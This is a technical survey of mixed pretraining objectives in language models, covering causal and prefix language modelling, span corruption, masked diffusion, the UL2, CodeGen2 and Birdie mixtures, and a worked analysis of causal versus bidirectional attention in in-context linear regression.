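# Mixtures of pretraining objectives in large language models and their effect on in-context learning and downstream capability

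## The training objectives and why they are combined

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of unlabelled text, then adapt it to instructions, conversation or particular tasks. During pretraining, the model learns to predict parts of the text from other parts. The pretraining objective defines what the model predicts, which text it predicts from, and the loss that scores each prediction. The most common objective is to predict the next word from the words before it. Some models instead learn to restore deleted words, or to continue a passage after reading its first part as a whole, and some train on several of these objectives in fixed proportions.

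Training a model on a mixture of objectives leaves less computing time for each one. The benefits of a mixture have to be measured experimentally, and they may depend on whether people prompt the finished model or train it further.

### Tokens, loss and attention

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often containing tens of thousands of tokens. For each position it has to predict, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually appears there. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss.

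Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks in which every position of the text repeatedly gathers information from other positions. This gathering step is attention. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced Google's model T5, writes it as a weighted sum over positions,

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{i,j}\, x_j ,$$

where an attention mask forces some of the weights to zero. Under causal attention $w_{i,j}=0$ whenever $j>i$, so a token draws only on itself and on earlier tokens. Under bidirectional attention every token may draw on every other. A prefix pattern combines the two: the first part of the text has bidirectional attention, the rest causal. The causal restriction is there for a reason. A model that has to predict the next token at every position, and that could also look ahead, would simply copy the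 answer.

Transformers also differ in layout. A decoder-only model has one stack of layers and treats the prompt and answer as a single sequence. An encoder-decoder model has two stacks. The encoder processes the input bidirectionally, and the decoder generates text token by token while attending to the encoder's output. An encoder-only model returns one output for each input token, which suits classification much better than text generation.

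### One sentence under four objectives

The T5 paper illustrates its objectives with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." Each of the ten words is one token in T5's vocabulary. The prefix and span examples below come from the paper, and the masks in the last row are one random draw.

| Objective | What the model sees | What it must predict | Usual attention |
|---|---|---|---|
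| Causal language modelling | "Thank", then "Thank you", then "Thank you for", and so on | The next word each time: "you", "for", "inviting" … | Causal |
| Prefix language modelling | "Thank you for inviting" | "me to your party last week." | Bidirectional over the first part, causal over the rest |
| Span corruption | "Thank you (gap 1) me to your party (gap 2) week." | "(gap 1) for inviting (gap 2) last (end)" | Bidirectional over the damaged text, causal over the answer |
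| Masked diffusion | "Thank (mask) for inviting (mask) to (mask) party last (mask)." | "you", "me", "your" and "week", each in its place | Bidirectional |

For a text of $N$ tokens and a model with weights $\theta$, the loss for causal language modelling is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{causal}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

The probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the whole text, so this sum is the negative logarithm of that probability. A transformer with causal attention computes all $N$ terms in one pass. Prefix language modelling uses the same sum but starts it after the split, because tokens in the prefix can attend to the tokens on their right, and scoring them would reward copying.

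Span corruption replaces short stretches of text with numbered marker tokens and trains the model to write out the missing text for each marker. The usual setting deletes 15% of the tokens. Span corruption is derived from masked language modelling, which also hides a fixed share of about 15% of the tokens but has the model predict each one in place.

Masked diffusion drops the fixed share. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, describe the procedure for their model LLaDA. For each text, training draws a number $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, replaces every token with a mask with probability $t$, and has the model predict all the masked tokens at once. Writing $x^t$ for the masked text, the loss is

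$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x^t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i:\,x^t_i=\text{mask}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x^t)\right].$$

Each draw masks about $tN$ tokens, so the factor $1/t$ brings its loss to the scale of the full text. With this weighting, the loss is an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the text's probability, so minimizing it trains a proper generative model, which masked language modelling with a fixed masking ratio does not guarantee. To write an answer, LLaDA starts with every position masked and fills in the tokens over several steps, masking some of its predictions again along the way. This loss is still standard in current work. *Roll Out and Roll Back* (2026) gives the version for training on prompts and responses, where only the response is masked, and notes that the loss teaches the model which token belongs at a masked position but not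 the order in which to reveal the tokens.

Two further objectives modify next-token training. Fill-in-the-middle moves a middle section of a document to its end, so that a next-token model learns to write it from the text on both sides. For example, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" becomes "Thank you for", "last week", "inviting me to your party". Multi-token prediction adds a loss for predicting tokens beyond the next one.

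The objectives also differ in how many tokens count towards the training loss for the same amount of text. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained on sequences of 626 tokens. Causal language modelling computed the loss on all of them, and prefix language modelling on half on average. Span corruption turned each sequence into roughly 512 input tokens and 114 target tokens, and computed the loss only on the targets, or 18% of the total. Masked diffusion, with the masking probability $t$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, computes the loss on half the tokens on average.

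### From GPT to UniLM

OpenAI's GPT (2018) was the first of the models behind this line of work. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer decoder-only transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on labelled data for each task. It beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. In the second stage they added the next-token loss, at half weight, to the task loss, and found that this helped the model generalise. Later that year, in *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued that reading only left to right makes a model worse at tasks such as question answering, where the words after a position matter as much as those before it. BERT is an encoder-only model trained with masked language modelling. T5 (2019) is an encoder-decoder model trained with span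 corruption, and it treats every task, including translation and classification, as producing output text from input text.

In *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to train one network on several objectives. Their model, UniLM, has about 340 million parameters. Every objective hides about 15% of the tokens and trains the model to predict them, and the attention mask alone determines what context the model can use. A third of the training is bidirectional. Another third uses a source and a target segment, with bidirectional attention in the source and left-to-right attention in the target. The rest is split evenly between left-to-right and right-to-left prediction. A learned vector added to each token identifies the objective. The mode tokens of later mixtures, which are placed before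 the input, serve the same purpose.

UniLM did well on both kinds of task. After further training on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test whose answers are stretches of the passage, it reached an F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) of 83.4, against 81.8 for the larger BERT model. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, it scored 82.5 when it had to compose its answers, compared with 45.4 for an earlier generative system. The comparison with BERT doesn't isolate the effect of mixing, because Dong and colleagues started UniLM from that BERT model's weights and trained it for about 770,000 more steps. UniLM's lead could come from the mixture, the additional training, or both.

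### Objective, attention pattern and architecture

Throughout the literature, the training objective is hard to separate from the attention pattern and the architecture. The objective determines what the model must predict, the attention pattern determines which tokens each token can attend to, and the architecture is the arrangement of layers. Developers can vary these largely independently. For example, they can train a decoder-only model on span corruption by joining the damaged text and the answer into one sequence. In practice, however, certain combinations tend to appear together, and *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, warns against conflating the architecture with the way developers construct inputs and targets. The terminology is also ambiguous, since "prefix language model" can mean either the objective or a decoder-only model with the prefix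 attention pattern.

Devlin and colleagues built their smaller BERT model to match GPT in size, and it averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, against GPT's 75.1. They describe the two networks as nearly identical apart from the attention mask. But BERT also had a different training objective, used Wikipedia as well as books, and had a second training task of judging whether one sentence followed another. The comparison is evidence that these changes together improved performance, but it doesn't show which of them were responsible.

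The T5 experiments come closer to an answer because they test different combinations of objective and attention pattern. A decoder-only model trained with span corruption and then on SQuAD gave the exact answer 61.1% of the time with causal attention throughout, and 78.9% of the time when the only change was bidirectional attention over the input. Replacing span corruption with prefix language modelling in the second model lowered the score by only two points, to 76.9%, so the attention pattern mattered far more here than the objective did. The size of the effect depends heavily on the task, since the same change in attention added little more than one point to the usual score for English-to-German translation. All of these results come from small models after task-specific training, and they do not establish what happens when a large model has only a prompt to go on.

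An encoder-decoder model with 12 layers in each stack has about as many parameters as a 24-layer decoder-only model, but needs only about as much computation as a 12-layer one, because each token passes through only one of the stacks. Researchers comparing the two architectures can therefore match either size or computation, and the result may depend on which they choose. Wang and colleagues matched computation, so they compared encoder-decoder models of 11 billion parameters with decoder-only models of 4.8 billion.

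### Prompting and fine-tuning

In-context learning means doing a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) brought it to prominence with GPT-3, a causal model with 175 billion parameters. In the paper's terms, a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds more, usually 10 to 100 in the paper's experiments.

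Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on labelled examples of a task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. In multitask fine-tuning, developers train the model on many labelled tasks at once, each phrased as a prompt, in the hope that it will then handle prompts for tasks it was not trained on.

The same models can rank in opposite order in these two settings. Wang and colleagues found that the causal decoder-only model performed best with zero-shot prompts straight after pretraining, but the encoder-decoder model trained with span corruption performed best after multitask fine-tuning. A study that reports only one setting can therefore lead readers to choose the wrong objective for the other.

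Part of the explanation is format. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model trained only on span corruption has never seen an input without gap markers, and that every target it was trained to produce began with one. An ordinary English prompt is therefore unlike the inputs it was trained on. Fine-tuning can correct this because it changes the weights, whereas prompting relies on the behaviour the model has already learned. Fine-tuning thus draws more on what the model has learned to represent about a text, which gives an advantage to denoising objectives, which train models to restore damaged text. *Bidirectional Language Models Are Also Few-shot Learners* (2022) reports that such objectives beat causal language modelling after transfer to a task, but that researchers had not yet broadly shown that models like T5 could learn from prompts.

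The tests may also favor next-token models. Wang and colleagues used two benchmark collections, one of which reuses prompts that the GPT-3 team had tuned by hand for GPT-3. These prompts tend to resemble a passage to be continued more than an explanation of the task, and next-token models are trained to continue text.

A model can learn from its prompt without ever having trained on plain next-token prediction. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA, a model with 8 billion parameters, using masked diffusion. They tested it on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with five worked examples in the prompt for each question. LLaDA scored 65.9%, while Meta's causal LLaMA3 model of the same size scored 65.4%. These scores do not rank the objectives, because the models had different training data and LLaMA3 had seen over six times as much of it.

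### Reasons for mixing

The most general argument for a mixture is that if next-token models write well and denoising models understand well, a network trained on both objectives might do both, and developers would need to build and serve only one model. This is the main motivation of *UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), which combines several kinds of span corruption with prefix language modelling. Dong and colleagues had earlier argued that the objectives also help each other, because a network that must use context in several ways should form more general representations and overfit less to any one objective. But a mixture could just as conceivably leave a network of fixed size and training budget slightly worse at every task than a network specialised for that task. Distinguishing these outcomes requires comparing the mixture with each single objective at equal compute, and in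 the settings where that objective is strongest.

A second argument is that causal attention limits how a model processes its prompt. The model's representation of each sentence reflects only what came earlier, so when a question follows a long passage, the model processes the passage without access to the question. The T5 paper calls this limitation unnecessary, since the whole prompt is available before the answer begins. Brown and colleagues suspected that it hurt GPT-3's performance, and they noted weak few-shot results on tasks that involve comparing two sentences or rereading a passage. They had chosen a causal model because it is easy to sample from and to compute likelihoods with. They wrote that making bidirectional models work with few or no examples might give the "best of both worlds".

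*OpenMoE* (2024), which documents an openly released model, explains that its training mixture contained more prefix language modelling than UL2's default because the team considered the resulting zero-shot and in-context ability important. Results from Wang and colleagues give that choice little support. Straight after pretraining, their decoder-only model with prefix language modelling averaged 43.5% on the larger of their benchmark collections, compared with 44.2% for the causal model. However, half as many tokens counted toward the prefix model's training loss, so bidirectional attention may have helped, but not enough to make up for the difference.

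The case for gap-filling is more concrete. Programmers constantly work in the middle of files, but an ordinary next-token model cannot take account of what comes after the gap. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, mention tasks such as describing an existing function, adding import statements and completing a half-written function. Models trained with masking or span corruption do see both sides, but the gaps they train on are usually much too short for these tasks. *OpenMoE* cites the similarity between restoring deleted text and completing code as another reason for its mixture, but also reports difficulties in training with it. There is little doubt that suitable training teaches gap-filling, but it is an open question whether it makes models worse at ordinary left-to-right writing.

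Finally, a mixture might extract more from scarce text, though the sources seem to disagree about how data-efficient next-token prediction is. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* ranks masked prediction with bidirectional attention as the most data-efficient approach and next-token prediction as the least, because masked prediction uses context from both sides. Wang and colleagues regard next-token prediction as particularly efficient because every token yields a training signal. The first claim is about how much context is available for each prediction, and the second is about how many predictions a text provides.

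In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) observe that next-token models learn quickly but overfit when their training data repeats many times, while masked-diffusion models learn slowly but tolerate repetition. They propose training on both objectives, using next-token prediction for speed and masked diffusion to limit overfitting. A plausible reason for the difference is that the next-token prediction task is identical on every pass, whereas new random masks change the task each time a sentence repeats. If so, the benefit of adding masked diffusion should grow with the number of repetitions and be small for a model trained on each text only once.

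## How a mixture is specified and how its proportions are chosen

Developers who train on a mixture of objectives have to decide what each objective hides from the model and how often to use each one. They can use a few numbers to specify exactly what is hidden. The proportions are harder to justify, because properly testing a different set means training another model.

### One function for several objectives

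Tay and colleagues define every objective in UL2 as a setting of one function, SpanCorrupt$(\mu, r, n)$, which cuts spans out of a text and makes them the target. The mean span length in tokens is $\mu$, the corruption rate (the share of tokens removed) is $r$, and the number of spans is $n$. A text of $L$ tokens has roughly $rL/\mu$ spans, so $\mu$ and $r$ usually determine $n$. T5's standard span corruption, with $\mu = 3$ and $r = 0.15$, removes about 77 tokens from a 512-token text, in about 26 spans.

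Span corruption can be turned into causal or prefix language modelling by choosing certain parameter values. With $\mu = L$, $r = 1$ and $n = 1$, the function removes the whole text as a single span, and the model has to generate it from left to right. This is causal language modelling, except that the model also sees one marker token. Prefix language modelling with a prefix of $P$ tokens uses $\mu = L - P$, $r = 1 - P/L$ and $n = 1$, and the span must reach the end of the text. For a 512-token text with a 384-token prefix, $\mu = 128$ and $r = 0.25$.

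UL2 combines seven such settings, called denoisers. The table applies them to a text of 512 tokens, ignoring the markers.

| Group | Mean span length | Corruption rate | Spans (approx.) | Loss-bearing tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 3 | 15% | 26 | 77 |
| R | 8 | 15% | 10 | 77 |
| S | 128 (a quarter of the text) | 25% | 1, at the end | 128 |
| X | 3 | 50% | 85 | 256 |
| X | 8 | 50% | 32 | 256 |
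| X | 64 | 15% | 1 | 77 |
| X | 64 | 50% | 4 | 256 |
| Average of the seven | | 31% | | 161 |
| Causal language modelling | 512 | 100% | 1 | 512 |

R stands for regular denoising, which is close to T5's objective. Tay and colleagues suggest that its short masked spans help a model acquire knowledge more than they teach it to write fluently. S stands for sequential denoising, their name for prefix language modelling. X stands for extreme denoising, where the masked spans are long (12 tokens or more) or the corruption rate is high (30% or more). In a 512-token text, one 64-token span qualifies because of its length, and 85 three-token spans qualify because they remove about half the text. X is meant to bridge R and S, since the model has to generate a lot of text from limited context. The mixture has no separate causal objective, because Tay and colleagues regard it as a special case of prefix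 language modelling.

UL2's mode tokens identify the group (R, S or X) but not the exact denoiser, so four different settings share the X token. After pretraining, users can put the same token before a prompt or fine-tuning examples to call up the behaviour learned in that mode. However, Nijkamp, Hayashi and colleagues (2023), in *CodeGen2*, saw no notable difference with or without mode tokens and left them out of their code models.

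### Tokens read and tokens scored

If each of the seven denoisers receives the same amount of text, the mixture computes its loss on about 31% of the tokens, while causal language modelling uses all of them. The denoisers also have unequal influence, because the three with a 50% corruption rate supply 68% of the tokens used in the loss and prefix language modelling supplies only 11%.

The exact share depends on the implementation. UL2's published code adjusts each text's length to make the damaged version fill the input window, so denoisers with higher corruption rates receive longer texts. For the six span-corruption settings, this raises the scored share from 32.5% to about 37%, again ignoring markers.

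The result of a comparison with causal language modelling can therefore depend on whether the models read the same number of tokens or are scored on the same number. If both read 100 billion tokens, the causal model receives a training signal from all of them, and a model trained on the UL2 mixture receives one from about 31 billion. To be scored on 100 billion, the UL2 model would have to read about 318 billion, using roughly three times as much compute. It could easily do worse than the causal model when both read the same number of tokens, but better when both are scored on the same number. Matching the tokens read is the fairer test for a developer with a fixed amount of compute. Matching the tokens scored is more informative about how much a model learns from each prediction, although the predictions differ in difficulty, since a three-token gap with text on both sides is usually easier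 to fill than the end of a passage.

Nijkamp and colleagues tested whether scoring fewer tokens is harmful. They trained models of about one billion parameters with bidirectional attention and no loss on a prefix covering 0 to 90% of each sequence. After the first 100,000 steps, the models trained only on Python matched a causal baseline for most of the remaining training on HumanEval, a set of programming problems graded by running the generated code. Models trained on a corpus with 9.4% Python tokens stayed behind the baseline throughout and finished two points lower. The researchers suspect that this second set had too few scored Python tokens, and that the long Python-only run had hidden the problem. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

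Published token counts don't always show what a comparison held equal. Tay and colleagues report about 32 billion training tokens for their small models. That total corresponds to 512 tokens per example, although each example had room for 512 input tokens and another 512 target tokens. In *Birdie*, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) count both context and target tokens, so a passage used in a copying exercise counts twice toward the token budget.

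### Sampling objectives or adding losses

Most mixtures draw one objective for each example. If objective $k$ has probability $p_k$ and loss $\mathcal{L}_k$, training minimizes the average

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k p_k\,\mathcal{L}_k .$$

The alternative is to compute several losses on the same example and add them with weights $w_k$, as in GPT's fine-tuning stage. When $w_k = p_k$, both methods optimise the same loss on average. A weighted sum takes little extra compute when one pass through the network yields all the predictions, as it can for multi-token prediction. Span corruption and causal language modelling need different inputs, so adding their losses takes a separate pass for each. Sampling needs only one pass per example but gives a noisier training signal.

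In both cases, the nominal proportions are hard to interpret without knowing how training averages the loss. Averaging within each example first gives every example equal weight, but averaging over all scored tokens in a batch gives a 512-token causal example nearly seven times the weight of a regular span corruption example. A mixture split evenly by examples between the two objectives would then be 87% causal by loss weight.

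Mixtures also differ in how the data pipeline assigns objectives to text. By default, UL2's code splits the dataset into one part per denoiser, processes each part with its denoiser, and samples from the processed parts, uniformly unless the user sets other rates. Each document therefore appears under only one objective. Nijkamp and colleagues instead choose between causal language modelling and span corruption with equal probability for each sequence. Because a sequence may contain several source files, they apply the corruption within each file, so that no masked span crosses a file boundary.

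Mixing objectives can slow training if a batch contains inputs of different lengths and attention patterns, because the hardware wastes time on padding. Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) had this problem in *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* when they applied UL2 to a decoder-only model. The original pipeline padded the prefix before joining it to the target, which left empty positions in the middle of the sequence. They joined the two before padding, which fit more text into each sequence.

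Another way to keep throughput high is to assign each device a single objective. In a run on 64 processors, 48 could train on next-token prediction and 16 on span corruption. The system then averages their gradients and updates one shared set of weights. Each processor handles uniform batches, and the mixture is 75 to 25 at every step. The number of devices limits the possible ratios, and devices with the slowest objective make the others wait. The averaging rule matters here too, because the objectives influence the weights in a 75 to 25 ratio only if each device averages over its own scored tokens.

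### Published recipes and their grounds

Later developers changed UL2's proportions considerably. Tay, Wei and colleagues used the mixture to continue training PaLM, a causal model Google had already trained, and called the result U-PaLM. Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues trained code models on a version that was mostly next-token prediction in *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (2023). The scored shares below are calculated from the published settings, assuming that a randomly placed split falls halfway through the text on average.

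| Model | Causal | Prefix | Span corruption | Tokens scored | Main ground for the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | None | About 14% | About 86%, over six settings | 31% | Even split, with ablations |
| U-PaLM | None | 50% | 25% regular, 25% extreme | Up to 41% | Convenience |
| OpenMoE | None | 50% | Five settings at 10% each | 43% | Intuition |
| Code models of Orlanski and colleagues | 60% | 20% | Two settings at 10% each | About 77% | None stated |
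| CodeGen2 | 50% | None | 50%, with varying rates | Over 50% | Ablation, then simplicity |

Tay and colleagues started with an even split for UL2, then tested it by varying the spans, the corruption rates and the share of prefix language modelling. They concluded that a prefix share of about 20% works best and that 50% generally hurts. U-PaLM and OpenMoE nevertheless use 50%. This may not be a contradiction for U-PaLM, since PaLM had already learned to continue text and needed only a short additional run. U-PaLM's developers began with all seven denoisers and later settled on three as "quite simple and efficient" for continued training.

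*OpenMoE* gave only 20% of its mixture to denoisers with a 15% corruption rate, partly because its developers feared that so few loss-bearing tokens would slow learning. In an ablation, a model with 650 million parameters answered 1.4% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, after training on the mixture and 0.0% after training on prefix language modelling alone. Both scores are too close to zero to show much, and the ablation does not support the particular proportions because it tested only whether to mix at all.

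Orlanski and colleagues list their shares in an appendix without explaining them. They studied how to balance programming languages and used the same objectives for all their models, so their results don't show whether 60% is a good share for causal language modelling. They probably took the mixture from earlier work. Blouir and colleagues attribute the same mixture, with the same span settings, to a 2023 machine translation paper led by Xavier Garcia, who also co-wrote the code study and UL2.

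CodeGen2's mixture has the clearest experimental motive. Nijkamp and colleagues first trained a model with UL2's original settings and found that its first-attempt solve rate on HumanEval was 9 percentage points below that of a causal baseline. They attributed the gap to long prefixes, since UL2's prefix objective leaves on average only the last quarter of a text to predict. Raising that objective's share of the mixture from 14% to 50%, and shortening the average prefix from 75% to 50% of the text, consistently improved the results. These changes also raise the average share of text the model has to predict from 31% to roughly 41%, assuming the other denoisers split the rest of the mixture equally, so the improvement could come from shorter prefixes or from more predictions per text.

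For the final models, they dropped the prefix objective and gave causal language modelling a 50% share, arguing that uniform distributions over objectives and span lengths make the fewest assumptions about later tasks. They didn't compare 50% with other shares, so their ablation supports a large causal component more than it supports this exact number. Researchers have searched more extensively for the best next-token share in mixtures with masked diffusion.

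### Adjusting the mixture during training

Blouir and colleagues found in pilot runs that the best proportions differ between architectures and change during training, which a fixed recipe doesn't account for. Their method, Birdie, chooses new proportions at regular intervals, based on how the model's losses have responded to earlier choices.

Blouir and colleagues developed Birdie for state space models, which read text into a memory of fixed size. Unlike a transformer, a state space model can keep only some of what it reads, and such models are poor at retrieving details from a long prompt. Blouir and colleagues suspect that next-token prediction is partly responsible, because a model can usually predict the next word from the last few. Birdie therefore adds objectives that require retrieval. One is plain copying. In another, selective copying, the model must produce the words between two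 given phrases. For the sentence "Birds sing in the morning", with the start "Birds" and the end "the", the answer is "sing in". The mixture also includes restoring shuffled text, rewriting a damaged passage in full, span corruption, prefix language modelling and next-token prediction.

Most of these objectives come in several configurations. Span corruption, for example, has four ranges of text length, three corruption rates and three mean span lengths, which makes 36 configurations. The mixture at any moment is a list of probabilities, one for each configuration.

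For the first 250 steps, training samples the objectives uniformly. Birdie then measures the loss on every configuration at set points, eventually every 1,000 steps, and converts each change into a reward. If the loss goes from $\ell_{\text{old}}$ to $\ell_{\text{new}}$, the reward is

$$R = -100\,e\,\tanh\!\left(e\,\sqrt{\ell_{\text{old}}\,\ell_{\text{new}}}\;\Delta^3\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}}}{\ell_{\text{old}}},$$

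limited to the range from −1 to 1, where $e$ is Euler's number. (The paper prints $\Delta$ with the opposite sign, which would penalize improvement, but its worked example fits the version given here.) The cube makes small fluctuations almost irrelevant. A drop from 4.5 to 4.2 earns about 0.95, while a drop of 1% from the same starting point earns only 0.003. The square root makes progress harder to earn on losses that are already low, so a fall from 0.6 to 0.52 is worth about as much as the fall from 4.5 to 4.2, although it is twice as large in percentage terms. Birdie averages the rewards within each type of objective and adds up the averages, so that an objective with 36 configurations doesn't outweigh one with a single configuration.

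A small neural network learns to predict these rewards from the history of losses and proportions. At every measurement, Birdie trains this network for another 200 steps and generates 2,048 random sets of proportions. It then averages the eight sets with the highest predicted total reward and uses the result until the next measurement. Blouir and colleagues had tried an existing method for adjusting masking rates, based on a Gaussian process (a statistical model for predicting an unknown function from a few measurements), but it couldn't handle such varied objectives.

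The main experiments used models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on about 32 billion tokens. The table shows results for a transformer and for Hawk, a state space model, after instruction tuning. The SQuAD V2 column shows how often a correct answer appears anywhere in the model's response. In the story test, the model chooses the missing part of a short story.

| Model and training | SQuAD V2 | Missing story part | Average of 21 general tasks |
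|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, next-token prediction | 16.6% | 33.1% | 39.6% |
| Hawk, Birdie with causal processing | 27.2% | 41.5% | 40.8% |
| Hawk, Birdie with bidirectional prompt | 55.8% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| Transformer, next-token prediction | 63.6% | 41.9% | 40.4% |
| Transformer, Birdie with bidirectional prompt | 76.1% | 42.2% | 39.7% |

The causal version of Birdie isolates the effect of the objectives, which is substantial for Hawk on both specialised tests. On SQuAD V2, however, most of the gain comes from processing the prompt in both directions. The transformer also improved there, but it had no causal version, so the objectives' contribution is unknown. Differences on the general tasks are small, and next-token prediction was slightly ahead for both architectures before instruction tuning.

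After brief fine-tuning on the task, the models looked up numbers in phone books of 750 to 800 entries. Hawk models trained with Birdie found a single number in all 1,024 phone books, whereas Hawk models trained on next-token prediction did poorly even with one number. Accuracy fell as the models had to retrieve more numbers at once, up to 32. Transformers did well with either kind of training.

To test whether the proportions need to change during training, which the results so far don't show, Blouir and colleagues trained a simpler state space model on UL2's mixture and on a fixed mixture of Birdie's objectives. Neither model learned the phone-book task, even after an extensive search over fine-tuning settings, while the same architecture trained with Birdie did much better. UL2's failure is easy to explain because its mixture contains no copying. The fixed mixture is the more important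 comparison, and Blouir and colleagues take its failure as evidence that the proportions need to change during training.

But the fixed proportions had been tuned by hand on models of 110 million parameters, using general benchmarks that don't test long-range retrieval. A fixed mixture with more copying might have done as well. A better control would hold the proportions constant at their average over a whole Birdie run.

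There are some signs that the best proportions change during training. Training a model to rewrite damaged passages also improved plain copying and the restoring of shuffled text, so much that Birdie could nearly stop sampling those two objectives. Selective copying kept improving at any sampling rate once the model had seen enough examples. A fixed mixture would keep using compute on skills the model already had. Finding the fixed proportions by hand also took more than 50 training runs of about five hours each, so an automatic method could be worth using even if it only matched a well-chosen fixed mixture.

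## Theory: how the objective shapes in-context learning

On SQuAD V2, Birdie's state space model gained more from processing its prompt in both directions than from its new objectives. Theorists have looked for an explanation in a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. Their best-known result is about attention patterns rather than objectives. Causal and bidirectional attention give a model different access to the examples in its prompt.

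### Linear regression inside a prompt

The usual mathematical model of in-context learning replaces text with numbers. A prompt consists of $n$ pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ and a query $x_q$, and the network has to predict the query's label. In the simplest case $y_i = w x_i$, where $x_i$ is a vector of inputs and $w$ a vector of weights. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the network can't memorise them and has to infer them from the pairs. The standard statistical method is least squares, which chooses the $w$ that minimises

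$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Gradient descent finds the same solution in steps. With step size $\eta$, each step is

$$w \leftarrow w + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - w x_i)\,x_i^\top .$$

Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023), in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, analyse a transformer whose layers carry out these steps, using a construction from earlier work by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues. Each pair is one token, which stores $x_i$ and a number $\delta_i$ that starts out equal to the label $y_i$. The attention is linear, meaning that it omits the usual softmax function, and the weight between two tokens is simply the inner product of their inputs. Each layer then updates every token by

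$$\delta_j \leftarrow \delta_j - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\, x_i^\top x_j .$$

If the sum covers all $n$ pairs, then after $l$ layers $\delta_j$ equals the residual $y_j - w^{(l)}x_j$, where $w^{(l)}$ is the result of $l$ steps of gradient descent from zero. The query has no label, so it starts with $\delta = 0$ and ends with $-w^{(l)}x_q$, the negative of the prediction. Ding and colleagues prove that as layers are added, the prediction converges to the least-squares prediction and the error shrinks geometrically.

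Under causal attention, the sum for pair $j$ stops at $j$. The query can still attend to every pair, but the first pair's residual reflects only one pair and the tenth pair's reflects ten. Each position therefore has its own weight vector $w_j$. With ever more layers, these vectors approach limits that satisfy

$$w^*_{j+1} = w^*_j + \frac{(y_{j+1} - w^*_j x_{j+1})\,x_{j+1}^\top}{\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2}.$$

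This is online gradient descent, which handles one pair at a time. Each update fits the newest pair exactly, even if that worsens the fit to earlier ones. Online gradient descent generally needs shrinking steps to converge to the least-squares solution, but the steps here don't shrink. Ding and colleagues conclude that the causal network may not reach that solution, however many layers and examples it has.

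How much this matters depends on label noise. Without noise, one $w$ fits all the pairs, and no update can move the estimate further from it, so enough varied examples will bring the causal network close to the right answer. With noise, the last update always fits the noise in the last pair.

### Three pairs by hand

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the prompt contains the $(x, y)$ pairs (1, 3), (2, 2) and (1, 5). Fitting $y = wx$ to each pair alone gives weights of 3, 1 and 5. Least squares on all three pairs gives $w = \sum x_i y_i / \sum x_i^2 = 12/6 = 2$.

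An update on all three pairs at once, with $\eta/n = 1/12$, is $w \leftarrow w + (12 - 6w)/12$. Starting from $w = 0$, repeated updates give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. The order of the pairs has no effect because the update uses only sums over them.

Updating on one pair at a time, with each step large enough to fit the pair exactly, gives $w = 3$ after A, 1 after B and 5 after C. In the order C, B, A, $w$ is 5, then 1, then 3. For a query of $x = 2$, the two orders predict 10 and 6, while least squares predicts 4. With one-dimensional inputs, each exact fit erases the effect of all earlier pairs. With more dimensions, some earlier information survives because an update changes $w$ only in the direction of the newest input. Smaller steps weaken the effect of order but don't remove it. If every step is 0.1 times the residual times the input, one pass ends at $w = 1.02$ for A, B, C and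 at 0.93 for C, B, A.

The table applies the layer-by-layer construction to the same pairs, again with $\eta/n = 1/12$, and shows the weight behind the query's prediction.

| Layers | Bidirectional, any order | Causal, order A, B, C | Causal, order C, B, A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.20 | 2.02 |
| Limit | 2 | 5 | 3 |

With one layer, the attention pattern makes no difference, because every token holds its original label and the query can attend to all of them. The networks differ from the second layer on, when the query attends to residuals that earlier positions computed from incomplete information.

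### What the theorem assumes

The construction has no softmax, feed-forward layers or positional information, and its weights are set by hand. Ding and colleagues justify these weights by citing other researchers' proof that a linear-attention network learns them in training. But that proof covers only a single layer, where the two attention patterns make the same prediction.

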